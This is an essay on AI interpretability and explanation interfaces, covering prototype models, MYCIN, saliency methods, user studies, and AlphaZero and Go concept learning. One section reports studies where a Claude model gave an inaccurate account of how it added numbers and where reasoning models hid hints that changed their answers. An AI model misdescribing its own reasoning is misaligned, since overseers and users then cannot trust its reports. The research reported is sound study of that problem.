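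Their model first divides a picture into parts, such as separate objects. It compares each part with a set of prototypes, which are small pictures chosen during training, and finds the most similar one. Each prototype has a list of concepts, which the model then assigns to the part. The meaning of "red" is therefore explicit, because a part counts as red if it looks enough like one of the prototypes listed as red. A person can go through the table of prototypes and check whether each picture matches its list.

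To make each picture accurately represent its prototype, the program replaces the prototype halfway through training with the closest part of a real picture in the training data. It also calculates similarity from the prototype's picture alone, so the prototype cannot carry information that the picture lacks. The program rounds the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage.

To test whether the table helps with repairs, the researchers trained the model on pairs of handwritten digits with some deliberately wrong labels. Some prototypes then looked like one digit but were listed as another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such table to edit.

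Handwritten digits are an easy case, because anyone can see that a 1 is not a 5. A picture may be a poor guide to subtler mistakes. If the grower's model had a prototype of a red tomato under a yellow lamp, listed as "coloured", the grower would probably approve it, because the tomato is fully coloured. The grower could not tell from the picture whether the model was responding to the fruit or to the light. Cutting out the background helps when the misleading clue is in the background, but the researchers used whole photographs for birds. Adding prototypes made the model more accurate on scenes of simple objects, but gave people more to check.

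### What does readability cost?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions and then trying to explain them. She argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief, especially when the data consist of measurements that already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure.

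The pneumonia case ultimately supports her. In the 1990s the researchers lost considerable accuracy by rejecting their neural network for a simpler model. But in 2015 Caruana and his colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to the problem. It adds up separate contributions from each measurement and from some pairs of measurements, and each contribution can be drawn as a graph. It was as accurate as the best unreadable methods, and doctors could see the misleading effect of asthma on its graph and remove it. Much of the earlier loss therefore came from the particular readable model the researchers had. Shapiro's results on endings also support this, since the readable trees made no errors once he had corrected them.

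Photographs are harder because someone has to decide which concepts to look for. Colamonaco and colleagues compared several designs on adding two handwritten digits, identifying birds, and a task with celebrities' faces. Two of the designs have a side channel that passes extra information to the second stage, bypassing the named concepts.

| Model | Digits | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.2% | 84.7% | 64.5% |
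| Concept bottleneck | 99.6% | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Side channel to a neural network | 99.4% | 84.8% | 64.9% |
| Side channel that selects a logical rule | 99.2% | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Prototypes | 99.7% | 83.0% | 63.4% |

Using named concepts reduced accuracy only slightly in all three tasks. On birds, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. However, the ordinary network used for comparison there was fairly weak. Koh and colleagues trained one in 2020 that identified far more birds, so the table does not show that readable models match the best unreadable ones. On faces, the concept bottleneck predicted the named concepts with 81.3% accuracy and the prototype model with 78.5%, so many of the reasons given for their answers must have been wrong even when the answers were right. Adding side channels lowered concept accuracy to about 77% but did not reduce task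 accuracy, because those models could use information that bypassed the named concepts.

All of these tasks suit human concepts unusually well. A sum depends only on the digits, and birdwatchers have spent generations working out which features distinguish species. Parisini and colleagues found that accuracy drops when the list of concepts is incomplete, and for a new task nobody may know which concepts are missing. People also have to label the training examples with every concept. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that a model trained on pictures and text could do the labelling, but the labels would follow that model's version of each concept, which somebody would also have to check.

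Mouton and colleagues' study of tissue images is the clearest evidence against Rudin's view, at least as a general rule. Discouraging a network from using features too faint for people to see made it less accurate on ordinary images, though more accurate on degraded ones. A model restricted to concepts that a pathologist can name would presumably also lose the information in those features.

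## Do explanation interfaces prevent misunderstanding?

Engineers who cannot build a system out of human concepts can still add an explanation interface, which shows users why the system reached a result. Michie and Johnston doubted that a friendlier display could make an opaque program understandable. Their objection hardly applied to the earliest explanation interfaces, because the programs behind them used rules that people had written.

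### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could identify it and checked which facts each rule required. Finding each missing fact became a new goal, which it pursued by applying more rules or asking the doctor.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor responds by typing WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the bacterium. It reports having already established that a standard dye test was negative and that the bacterium is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is trying to use: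 if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 out of 1) that the bacterium belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

The doctor types WHY again, and the program replies that it will use the category to identify the bacterium. HOW instead traces a statement back to its source. When the doctor types HOW and the number of the statement about oxygen, the program names the rule that led to it. When the doctor does the same for the dye test, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

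Both commands relied on a tree in which the program recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the smaller goals those rules had created. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. Turning a rule into English was fairly easy because the programmers had written all the rules from 60 basic units, each with its own fill-in-the-blank phrase.

MYCIN's explanations were therefore faithful, meaning that they described the process that produced the output. The rules on the screen were the ones the program had just run. Thompson could tell the chess masters only that a move was in the table, but a doctor using MYCIN could trace every step back to a rule or to something the doctor had typed.

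### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to teach medical students with its rules, using a program called GUIDON. In a 1983 article, which became the chapter *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reported that the explanations were surprisingly little help to students.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old, because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. The program contained neither of these facts. A student who asked about the decision would be correctly shown the rule and the patient's age, but would not learn why the rule was a good one. The reason matters most when a doctor has to consider breaking the rule, because the doctor needs to know that the danger is stained teeth to weigh it against a life-threatening infection.

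Another rule listed three bacteria likely to cause meningitis in patients who take steroids, starting with *E. coli* at 0.4. Again, the rule did not include the reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The number was also easy to misread. Clancey explains that these ratings generally mixed how probable a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A doctor who took 0.4 to mean a 40% chance would have had a different concept from the specialists', even though the program displayed the number correctly.

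The order of MYCIN's questions also often lacked a medical reason. A student might reasonably ask why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, since a good doctor often has a reason for asking one question before another. MYCIN usually followed a particular order because someone had entered one rule before the other.

Clancey proposed storing more kinds of knowledge with each rule, such as the causes that support it, the categories it belongs to, and the plan that makes it worth trying at a given moment. That knowledge was hard to get. When he asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they did not seem to be describing steps they had consciously taken. This fits Michie's view that specialists can put little of a complex skill into words.

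At the time, Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than ten years later he decided a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". Unlike the program, the doctors could connect the rules to everything else they knew about medicine.

### Highlights, examples and written reasons

A neural network's weights don't contain explanations in English, so engineers have to produce them another way. Many interfaces highlight the parts of the input that seem to have affected the output, such as an area of a scan or a word in a sentence. A common method alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and uses those changes to score each part of the input.

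Suppose such a method tests the tomato program on photograph 1, which shows a red tomato under yellow lamps. If the method lowers only the redness, the output is still "ripe". If it lowers only the yellowness of the light, the output changes to "unripe". The method would therefore highlight the yellow light, and the grower would discover the problem. But if the method tries only combinations like those in the grower's photographs, redness and yellow light will usually decrease together, and the method cannot show which of them changed the output. Lobet and Chiaromonte point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) that when features are correlated like this, several explanations can fit a model's behaviour equally well.

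They also object that these methods assume a network assigns an importance to each part of its input, which most networks are not designed to do. They conclude that any explanation added afterwards is a rationalisation. This seems too strong, because if changing the light changes the answer, that is a true and useful fact about the program, even if it does not describe its internal steps.

Lobet and Chiaromonte propose a network that has to build its answer out of its explanation. For each input, it chooses a set of weights and calculates

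output = *a* + sum of (weight × feature)

For photograph 9, the green tomato under the lamps, such a network might assign a weight of 0 to redness and 1 to yellowness. If *a* is −5, the output is −5 + (0 × 1) + (1 × 8) = 3, and a positive output means "ripe". The weights are both the explanation and a step in the calculation, so they cannot misdescribe that step. But the network that sets the weights is still opaque. One version of the design classified pictures of simple shapes accurately, yet its highlights picked out the shapes little better than chance.

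Even an accurate highlight shows only where something important is. If an interface highlights a tomato, the grower can't tell whether the network responded to its colour, its outline or the shine on its skin. Interfaces that use concepts are meant to show this. A concept bottleneck model is built with named concepts, while other interfaces explain a trained network by displaying pictures that activate it in a similar way. The user then has to work out what the pictures have in common.

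A language model can write out its reasons. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read and looks the most like a person's.

### The wrong account of a correct sum

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable substitute for the network, traced which of its components influenced which others, and tested some of these links by changing the components. They found two parallel routes, one that estimated the total and another that computed its last digit exactly.

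The rough estimate and the last digit are together enough to determine the sum. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. If the rough estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This is a correct way to do the sum, but it did not accurately describe how the model had done it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only part of what happens inside the network, so the researchers may have missed other steps.

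The mistake did no harm here, since both methods give 95, but it could mislead someone about other sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the model's account would expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably, which the two routes the researchers found don't guarantee.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to expect this text to be faithful, because the model can use it when producing the answer, but it may still leave things out. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions. Researchers add something to the question that should not affect the answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct options in earlier examples. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions what they added.

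Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to models that reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

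Both models date from early 2025, and such figures depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* describes another study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That study used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A model with a low score may still have used most of the steps it wrote down but left out the decisive influence. A reader would have trouble noticing the omission, because an argument can be complete and convincing without mentioning the hint.

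### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

A more faithful explanation should be more useful, but researchers had rarely tested how much more. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of an explanation and measured how well people could predict a system's decisions.

They recruited 200 people with university degrees. Each person saw wavy lines on a graph and had to predict whether a simulated AI would put each line in class A or class B. Class A lines had a peak added at a random position, and class B lines had a valley. The rest of the line contained peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A coloured highlight marked the part that supposedly decided the class.

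One group saw highlights in the right place, with a little visual noise. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. Everyone practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after each, then predicted its decisions for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
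|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people in the bottom two groups learned almost nothing. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive. Many researchers rank explanation methods by small differences in measured accuracy. These results suggest that such differences may not matter to users, but that larger ones do.

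The result in the top row is in some ways the most discouraging. About three-quarters of the group could not describe the rule, even though it was only "peak or valley", the highlights were as accurate as the researchers could make them, and people had practised with feedback. Some people scored high, while others stayed near chance. The highlights showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. Most people spent only about 12 minutes on the whole study, so some might have found the rule with more practice.

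People who rated the explanations higher were noticeably better at predicting the AI only in the group that saw fully correct highlights. This is a problem for companies that judge an explanation interface by asking users whether they like it, because users seldom know whether the highlights they see are correct.

### A clear model with a large mistake

Some models are so simple that they can be shown in full, so the explanation is the model itself and must be faithful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people the whole model helps them use it well, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

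People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each measurement, such as floor area, by a fixed amount and added up the results. In the first experiment, 1,250 people either worked without the model or saw one of four versions of it. The model used either two or eight measurements, and it displayed either the whole calculation or only the resulting price. All four versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour should have come from the presentation.

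People who saw the two-measurement formula were the best at predicting the model's price estimate for a new apartment, but this was the only clear benefit. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model's estimates no more closely than people who saw only the eight-measurement model's estimates, although nearly everyone would have done better by following them.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the second and third bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who could see the formula could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see it (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

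The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People who saw the model's formula made larger errors on its price than people who used the model without seeing the formula, and people who worked without any model made smaller errors than either group.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula took up so much attention that people failed to look at the apartment. Two later experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a short note when an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

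The formula with two measurements lies well inside Michie's human window, since anyone could do the calculation on paper. The experiments show that people can follow a model without checking whether it makes sense. A person working out how the formula reached its price may not have considered whether three bathrooms are plausible in a one-bedroom apartment.

### Would the grower notice the lamps?

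A user might do better if the interface showed the suspicious feature directly. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) set up a situation much like the tomato grower's. Their 59 participants judged a simulated AI that decided whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each decision, the interface showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way.

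The five pictures showed which features the AI was using. If the person was close to the tracks in all five, the AI was taking distance into account, and if the distance varied, it wasn't. The same applied to which way the person was facing, what they were doing, and the background. The background was irrelevant to danger, so a good system would ignore it and its five pictures would have varied backgrounds.

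Participants first watched a video warning that pictures can be too similar, and that an AI with such narrow concepts might fail on other images. They then rated how well the AI had done in 128 cases, from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures matched | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
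| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly gave the AI higher ratings for using the three relevant features. They should have given it lower ratings for using the background, but on average this made no significant difference to their ratings. Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred matching ones. The preference for matching backgrounds was strongest in some of the cases where the AI ignored distance. There, the AI appeared to rely on the background instead of the danger, much as the tomato program relied on the lamps, and people rated it more highly for doing so.

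Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question. They may have asked whether each feature mattered for danger rather than whether the AI was using it, and ignored the background because it was irrelevant to danger. A person who reasons this way will notice when an AI misses something important but not when it uses something irrelevant.

The participants were not railway experts, and the AI was simulated. Experts might do better, but real cases would also be harder. In this study the same background appeared repeatedly, while a real network might rely on something less obvious, such as sunny weather. In earlier studies, people recognised some misleading features from explanations of this kind, but those were usually isolated details, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

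### Repairing a misunderstanding in conversation

When two people misunderstand each other, they usually resolve it by talking. An interface could let a user do the same with a machine by correcting its interpretation of a word as well as its output. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer propose a way to design such interfaces in *Alignment Games* (2026).

Their main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has in mind bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so this is a concept mismatch and neither side has made an error. If the person replies "make it less childish", the AI might change the lettering when the problem was the amount of text, or spoil something that was already right.

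Subramonyam and colleagues describe each side's interpretation as a "frame", which lists the features that matter, the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, and which are most important. A mismatch can then be located in a specific part of the frame, and each kind of mismatch has its own repair.

| Where the frames differ | In the poster example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
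| Which features matter | The AI considers colour and imagery but not the amount of text | Add the missing feature |
| What a feature should be like | The AI takes "playful" to mean visually busy | Say what "playful" does not include |
| What matters most | The AI puts novelty ahead of readability | Change the order |
| What kind of thing it is | The AI treats the poster like a birthday invitation | Suggest a children's museum poster instead |

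The interface would display the AI's frame, and the user would change it before the AI tried again. The researchers developed the scheme from work in cognitive science and more than 200 hours of discussion, and checked it against breakdowns that other researchers had reported in existing tools. Their examples from teaching materials, creative programming and essay writing show that the scheme can describe many misunderstandings, but not that using it reduces them. Testing that would require comparing the scheme with ordinary prompting and measuring how well users predict what the AI will do next.

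The displayed frame may also be unfaithful. Subramonyam and colleagues say that it represents the AI's interpretation for practical purposes, and they do not assume it exposes the model's internal state. A language model could list "little text" as a priority just as the Claude model described carrying the 1. But the user can test an entry in the frame by changing it. If the next poster changes accordingly, the entry probably has some influence on the result. Doctors using MYCIN did not need such a test, because the program displayed the rules it ran.

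This kind of repair suits tasks like making posters, where the user can see immediately whether the result is right. It would help the grower less, because the grower was satisfied with the program's answers and had no reason to start a conversation about them.

### When do explanations improve decisions?

Single experiments can be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at many together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on experiments in which people sorted cases into categories. Haag measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

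On average, people who had an AI's advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice would beat about 70% of people working alone. But most of the benefit came from the advice itself. People with explanations scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, so the average person with explanations would beat about 54% of that group.

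The true figure may be even smaller. In the studies with the least risk of bias, the added benefit of explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Highlights, similar examples, and descriptions of what would have changed the answer all had small average effects.

Explanations can help in some cases and do harm in others, even if their average effect is small. Baer and colleagues review several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Accepting wrong answers like this is called over-reliance. In other studies, explanations reduced it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without any gain in accuracy. This suggests that the harm may arise when users treat the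 mere presence of reasons as evidence.

Whether users find out when they were wrong seems to matter. According to The Living Library, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 on a similar scale. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* and recorded whether participants had learned the right answer after each case.

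| What participants received | Result compared with the better of person and AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and the right answers | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanations without the right answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

These figures do not contradict Haag's, because the comparison is different. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, people with its advice are right in 80%, and people who also see explanations are right in 81%. The explanations have helped slightly, but people are still nine percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

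Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations then give them something to learn from. Without feedback, people have nothing to check an explanation against. The researchers found no evidence that feedback made a difference when there were no explanations. The evidence is limited because only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

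An explanation also has to contain something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments on text. In one, people tried to detect deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped, because most people can already tell which words in a review are favourable without having them highlighted. The paper suggests that designers first test people without explanations, find out what they miss, and choose explanations that supply it.

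Asking users for their own judgement before they see the machine's, and pointing out unusual cases, both seem to have helped with the apartments. An interface that does neither may still make people feel that they understand, and the evidence on over-reliance suggests that this can be worse than offering no explanation. The evidence does not support simply displaying as much of the model as possible, and Haag's results give little reason to expect that switching from one type of explanation to another will help by itself.

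Feedback is harder to provide where mistakes matter most. A doctor may not learn for years whether a prediction about cancer was right, and a supervisor who shuts down a reactor may never learn whether the shutdown was necessary. Training on old cases with known outcomes could partly replace this feedback, if they include some that the machine got wrong. For the tomato grower, a photograph of a green tomato under the lamps that the program labelled "ripe" would probably be a better explanation than any highlight. But this training covers only the failures that somebody has already found.

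## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

Past cases can teach people where a machine goes wrong. Teaching them a concept that only the machine has is harder, because nobody can say beforehand what the concept is. An early attempt, in the 1980s, involved a single expert and another of Thompson's chess tables.

### An expert and a table

Thompson's table covered the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess books had held that the side with the knight could draw by using a set-up associated with the writers Kling and Horwitz. The table showed that the side with the bishops wins. John Roycroft, who edited *EG*, a magazine about chess endings, published the result in 1983 and set out to learn how the win works.

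The table had about 121 million entries, including some for illegal positions. Each entry recorded only whether White wins and in how many moves, so Roycroft had to find the ideas himself by querying the table over a long period. He described one sample win as a sequence of five phases, and *EG* published detailed accounts of how to play the ending.

Researchers later tested Roycroft's play, and Michie and Bratko discussed what they had learned from the ending in a 1987 article. Michie and Hayes-Michie call the result at least partial mastery. Roycroft had learned a good deal about the ending but could not master all of it. The researchers had been looking for a problem too complex for any human concepts to cover, and his progress persuaded them to move on to a harder ending, the one they had asked thirteen grandmasters about, most of whom never replied.

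The trial tested one specialist and had nobody to compare him with, so it is weak evidence of how most people would do. It does suggest that an expert with enough time can get usable ideas out of a table that contains none. But Roycroft invented his phases himself. A neural network may already have concepts, and if so, a person might be able to learn them from it.

### Familiar ideas inside AlphaZero

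DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can nonetheless be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations. These concepts became predictable at around the same stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

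The overlap with human concepts may be weaker in the layers closest to a network's choice of move. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper representations may be alien, as they describe them, or the network may use a familiar concept early on and then no longer need to keep it in a readable form.

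### Extracting a new concept

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not, and published their method as a preprint in 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account.

The researchers began with positions where AlphaZero had learned something late in training. They found these by comparing two versions of the program and keeping the positions where the two disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

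AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible moves and replies. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that the search favoured and a line that it had considered and rejected. They ran the positions in both lines through the network and recorded the activations. Then they looked for a concept vector, a direction in the network's activation space that separates the two lines. If *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move *t* of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ is the list for the rejected line, the task is to find the vector *v* that makes

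|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

as small as possible, subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in *v* to zero, so the vector uses only a few of the network's units. This reflects the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy the condition, so any working version must require the chosen line to score higher by some margin.

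Here is an example with invented numbers, three units and a required margin of 1.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 0, −3 |
| After move 2 | 6, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 2, −1, 1 |

Only the first unit is higher in the chosen line after both moves. The smallest vector that works is (½, 0, 0). It gives the chosen line 2.5 and the other line 1.5 after the first move, and 3 and 2 after the second. The layers the researchers used have 16,384 units each.

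For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branched off later in the sequence, which makes it less likely that a vector fits by accident or mixes several ideas.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss any concept the network stores in another way, and that a real plan may involve several concepts at once.

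### Two filters

Most of the vectors were not useful. Some stood for ideas people already have, and others applied to only one position. The first filter kept a concept only if it could be taught to a weaker program.

For each vector, the researchers collected other positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They called these prototypes. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to copy the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

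The students that trained on prototypes improved more than the other students. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from prototypes being good training material in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

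The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers put 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In one late layer the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', a difference of about 5%. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, *k*, taken from one set or the other:

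novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of every thousand initial vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, which do not show everything people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it against a competent opponent. AlphaZero's network also encodes both sets of games, so the comparison may miss distinctions that people make and the network does not. Filtering by this score is a sensible way to narrow the list of concepts, but only people can show whether a concept is new to them.

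### Four grandmasters

The researchers therefore tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

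| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle a grandmaster developed a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The bishop ended up in the same place, but the detour drew the black pawn forward, which weakened the squares around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The sacrifice left White better, but it would have lost the game if the pawn had still been on its original square.

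A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn that had been sheltering White's own king. The player who studied this concept improved from zero out of four to two out of four, and described one of the ideas as useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the concept vector with vectors for ideas that people have named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links narrow down what the concept might mean but don't fully define it.

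This makes it hard to tell what the player learned. A player can improve at a set of puzzles by learning the machine's concept, or by forming a different concept that gives the same answers. The tomato grower's "ripe" matched the program's on eight photographs. Here, each concept had four test puzzles.

Performance rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

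A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the answers often broke ordinary chess principles. A player who noticed this could do better on the second set just by distrusting the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are hard to influence in this way because they constantly look for unobvious ideas. The second set may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player had a different set. And the player who gained most had started with zero, so that player's score could not have fallen.

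Some of the weaker programs trained on random positions as a control, but the grandmasters' trial had no equivalent. A similar test for people would show half the players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Michie's criterion for ultra-strong learning requires such a comparison. Without it, the four results show that some of the best players in the world moved closer to AlphaZero's choices after studying its examples, but not that the particular concepts caused the change. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger study.

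### What Go players took from AI

Many professional Go players have been learning from machines for about a decade. The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, a shoulder hit. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn from childhood to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

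David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview that some players thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake by the person placing its stones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his account. Silver says the move has since become part of Go knowledge.

He gives a second example from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing itself. Go players memorise joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people use and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study and play the new ones. Silver helped build the programs, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check the claim against published games. Nobody can tell from the games whether a player who copies a new joseki knows why it works, because a sequence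 of moves is easy to memorise, much like a line in Thompson's table.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change that copying would not so easily explain. They measured how much the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in others, which they called strategic tension. They used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to predict who will end up controlling each point. They then placed a stone at random, recorded how the predictions changed for each group of stones and each disputed area, and repeated this many times. Two parts of the board have a strong link if their predictions tend to shift together, whether towards the same player or opposite ones. The strength of a link also depends on the distance between the parts, the size of the disputed area and how exposed the groups are.

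The tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many areas are connected at once. If two areas have a link of 0.1 and nothing else is connected, the tension is 0.1. If a third area has links of 0.1 with both, the tension is 0.2. The researchers averaged the tension at each move over many games, then added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

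| Period | Tension in professional games |
|---|---|
| 1980–2007 | Fairly stable |
| From 2008 | Rising |
| 2016–2019 | Peak |
| Since then | Stable, but higher than before 2008 |

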